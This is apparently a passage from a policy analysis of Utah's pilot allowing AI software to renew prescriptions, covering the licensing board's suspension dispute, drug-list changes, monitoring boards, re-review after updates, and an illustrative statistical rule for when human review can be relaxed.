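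The trigger has to be a grave error, though, and many grave events are not caused by errors. Suppose the software renews blood thinners for 1,000 patients, and 3% of such patients have a serious bleed each year under ordinary care. About 30 would bleed even if every renewal were right, so a rule that paused the pilot after any serious bleed would pause it about every 12 days. Nolla's rule, an immediate pause after a severe adverse event, is workable for acne creams because severe events should be rare among its patients anyway. For blood thinners, a bleed should prompt a quick investigation of the renewal, and the pilot should pause if a physician finds that the software should have stopped instead of renewing.

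A serious error should count in full even if a reviewer catches it before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The patient is safe, but the error is still evidence of what the software would do without review.

### Utah's dispute over suspension

Utah had not published any such triggers when its medical licensing board tried to stop Doctronic's pilot. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its members also complained that they had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. They recommended an immediate suspension "pending further discussion".

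They cited no injured patient, wrong approval or figure from the pilot, and did not say what finding would satisfy them. It was reasonable to object without waiting for an injury. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes Smith from the board's March meeting: "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." But a suspension with no stated condition for ending it could last indefinitely, and the state had no way to answer their objection with evidence.

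Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd, the two state officials in charge, refused the next day because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This was a fairly strong reason not to suspend Phase One. If the physicians catch most wrong approvals, suspending the pilot would protect few patients and would end data collection. The same reason does not support starting Phase Two. In their reply, published by the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, the officials add that the AI office can modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". But the agreement sets no targets, so it is hard to identify a result that would fail to meet those benchmarks.

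On 6 May, the AI office responded to the objections about particular drugs. Its memorandum, which also dealt with access to health records, proposed these changes:

| Drugs | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures; send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first fill to 30 days, require a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year, and keep current laboratory results on file |
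| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew short tapering courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure diuretic | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The office based these proposals on how badly a mistake could hurt someone, without waiting for reviewers to find one. That is the right approach for rare dangers, which a sample of 250 cases would probably not include. The questions about bleeding would also make a patient who takes apixaban and has an undetected ulcer more likely to reach a physician.

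The office was less consistent about how risky the drug list had been. It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, access to patients' health records, partly because it said the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed requiring laboratory results for three blood-clotting drugs and chlorthalidone. If those drugs need the results, the argument for leaving record access optional is weaker than the office suggested.

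The memorandum also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". For claims about renewals, the office wanted to lift a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms affect safety as well as compensation, because liability gives a company a reason to stop before a regulator forces it to.

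Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for suspension on 13 May. On 21 May, the board unanimously ratified its letter, although two of the members present had not signed it. The vote also dealt with an objection from Steinagel and Boyd that the board should produce such letters only in public meetings. The members then voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office on how to regulate the pilots.

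The state dropped two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from the list but never suspended the pilot. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report, refers to several dropped drugs, including one for heart rhythm. The process changes in the state's slides may include the checks proposed in May, but the published lists of changes do not confirm that the bleeding questions or the schedule of physician visits were among them.

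The board gained more influence over later decisions. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board. HealthDay (2026) reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval, which is how the board came to choose the physician who will oversee its reviews. But neither Boyd's office nor the board has published how many errors would stop Doctronic's software.

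### Who should decide

The office that approved Doctronic's pilot also decides whether the pilot advances. Under the agreement, the office's director can change the company's safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, while the licensing board only advises. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to resolve the problem, and an inadequate plan nullifies the agreement.

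Steinagel and Boyd told the board that the state's only interest is finding the best policy. There is no evidence that they were insincere, but officials who chose a pilot and then defended it in public may find it hard to judge its results impartially. According to The Insider, five AI specialists supervise the pilot, and none of them is a physician. The office did consult medical professionals before the launch, but KUER notes that the reply to the board left out the professionals' overall conclusions.

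Clinical trials deal with this problem by appointing a data monitoring board, usually a few physicians and a statistician with no stake in the treatment. Before they see any data, the board members agree on the statistical limits for stopping early. They then see the results as they accumulate, while the people running the trial usually do not. The board can recommend stopping, changing or continuing the trial.

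Doctors prescribed flecainide to heart attack survivors to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. In 1989, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping treatment with flecainide and a related drug, encainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A physician who reviewed those prescriptions one at a time would probably have approved them because they followed common practice, and the danger became clear only from comparing deaths in the two groups.

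A monitoring board for an AI pilot could consist of two physicians, a pharmacist and a statistician, all paid by the state. It would need the case files and the follow-up data, because a company summary could omit cases the board ought to see. The board should publish its recommendations, so an official who overruled it would have to explain why.

Nolla's arrangement is a partial step in this direction. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot. The physician chosen by the licensing board is more independent, but one person cannot easily provide both clinical and statistical judgement. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and HealthDay describes weekly ones, so it is also unclear how soon physicians would see a bad prescription. At 20 prescriptions a day, software with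 a new fault could issue 140 before a weekly review began.

### Starting again after an update

A pass applies only to the version of the software that was tested, but Doctronic's agreement does not send the software back to full review after an update. Restarting the test after every update would be the simplest remedy, but at 50 renewals a month, even 145 clean cases take about three months. A company that updated its software every month would never leave full review, so it might delay a safety repair to avoid restarting the test.

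Matching the new review to the change makes more sense. If an update only adds a reason to escalate, physicians can check that the addition works and keep the existing pass. If it changes the rules for one drug, that drug can return to full review while the others continue. A new underlying language model could alter every step, from reading the label to judging the patient's answers, so it should restart the test for all drugs.

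For changes in between, the company could run the old and new versions on the same incoming requests. The old version would keep deciding, and physicians would read the cases where the two differed. If the versions differed on 2% of 1,000 monthly requests, physicians would have about 20 files to read each month. The most important would be those that the old version escalated and the new one would approve. An update that changes the questions patients answer would still need a fresh review with new patients.

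American and European rules already contain a similar idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices file a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, unless the provider specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it.

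### Official rules on the number of cases

None of these sets of rules appears to prescribe how many cases people must review before a system acts alone. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025, tells federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices. The memorandum lets each agency decide the size of the test, and it does not govern a state pilot like Utah's.

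In its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, the FDA likewise expects the company to propose its own test and the results that would count as success. A single number would make little sense for products that range from software for reading scans to heart monitors.

Whether the FDA will apply its device rules to AI prescribing is also unsettled. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. For now, a company in Utah has to meet criteria that the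 state sets.

The EU AI Act comes closest to the kind of rule that Utah lacks. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but lets the providers choose the thresholds. It sets a number of reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition). With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, and this requirement does not end after a first batch.

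### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an example for a pilot like Doctronic's, and no regulator has adopted it. A wrong approval is one that two physicians, reviewing the case separately, would both have stopped. A grave error is a wrong approval that could have killed or permanently injured the patient, even if a physician caught it. An independent monitoring board applies the rule to each medication group.

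A group moves from pre-issuance to retrospective review if it meets all of these conditions:

- The current version of the software passes Wald's test, with 1% as the good rate and 3% as the bad one.
- Reviewers have found no grave error by that version.
- At least 50 of the cases involved high-risk patients, with no wrong approvals among them.
- Reviewers caught at least 17 of 20 planted errors, which do not count towards the test.
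- Calls to 100 patients a month after renewal revealed no serious harm from a wrong approval.

A drug or group returns to pre-issuance review within a day if any of these occurs:

- Anyone finds a grave error. If the fault lies in a step that all drugs share, every group returns.
- A monthly spot-check of 50 approvals contains two or more wrong ones.
- An update changes the approval rules or the questions patients answer.

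The software stops approving renewals in a group if it fails Wald's test there. The whole pilot shuts down if any of these occurs:

- The software fails the test in three of the nine groups.
- A grave error recurs after the company reported that it had fixed the cause.
- The company conceals a grave error.

The exact numbers are debatable, but there are reasons for them. Reviewers who catch half of wrong approvals would find at least 17 of 20 planted ones only about once in 800 times, while reviewers who catch 90% would do so 87% of the time. If the software's true error rate were 1% in all nine groups, it would fail in three or more by bad luck less than 1% of the time.

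For example, in the group of heart and blood-pressure drugs, physicians find a wrong approval at case 60, so the group cannot pass at case 145. They find another at case 170, which rules out a pass at case 200. They find no more, and the software passes at case 254. The other conditions hold, so physicians begin to read approvals after the renewals are issued. Two months later, one of them finds that the software renewed lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, for a woman who had mentioned she was pregnant. The monitoring board counts this as a grave error. The same day, physicians telephone the patient and resume reading every renewal in the group. Engineers trace the fault to the way the software handles pregnancy in any conversation, so the other eight groups also return to full review. If the repaired version later makes the same mistake, the pilot ends.

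Doctronic's early results would probably not satisfy this rule. In the first five months, about 3% of the software's approvals were endorsed by neither of two physicians. If that were the true rate of wrong approvals under the definition above, the software would fail Wald's test about 95% of the time. A regulator that thought most of these disputes were harmless could count only the more serious ones, or allow a higher rate for minor errors, as long as it changed the rule before seeing the next batch.
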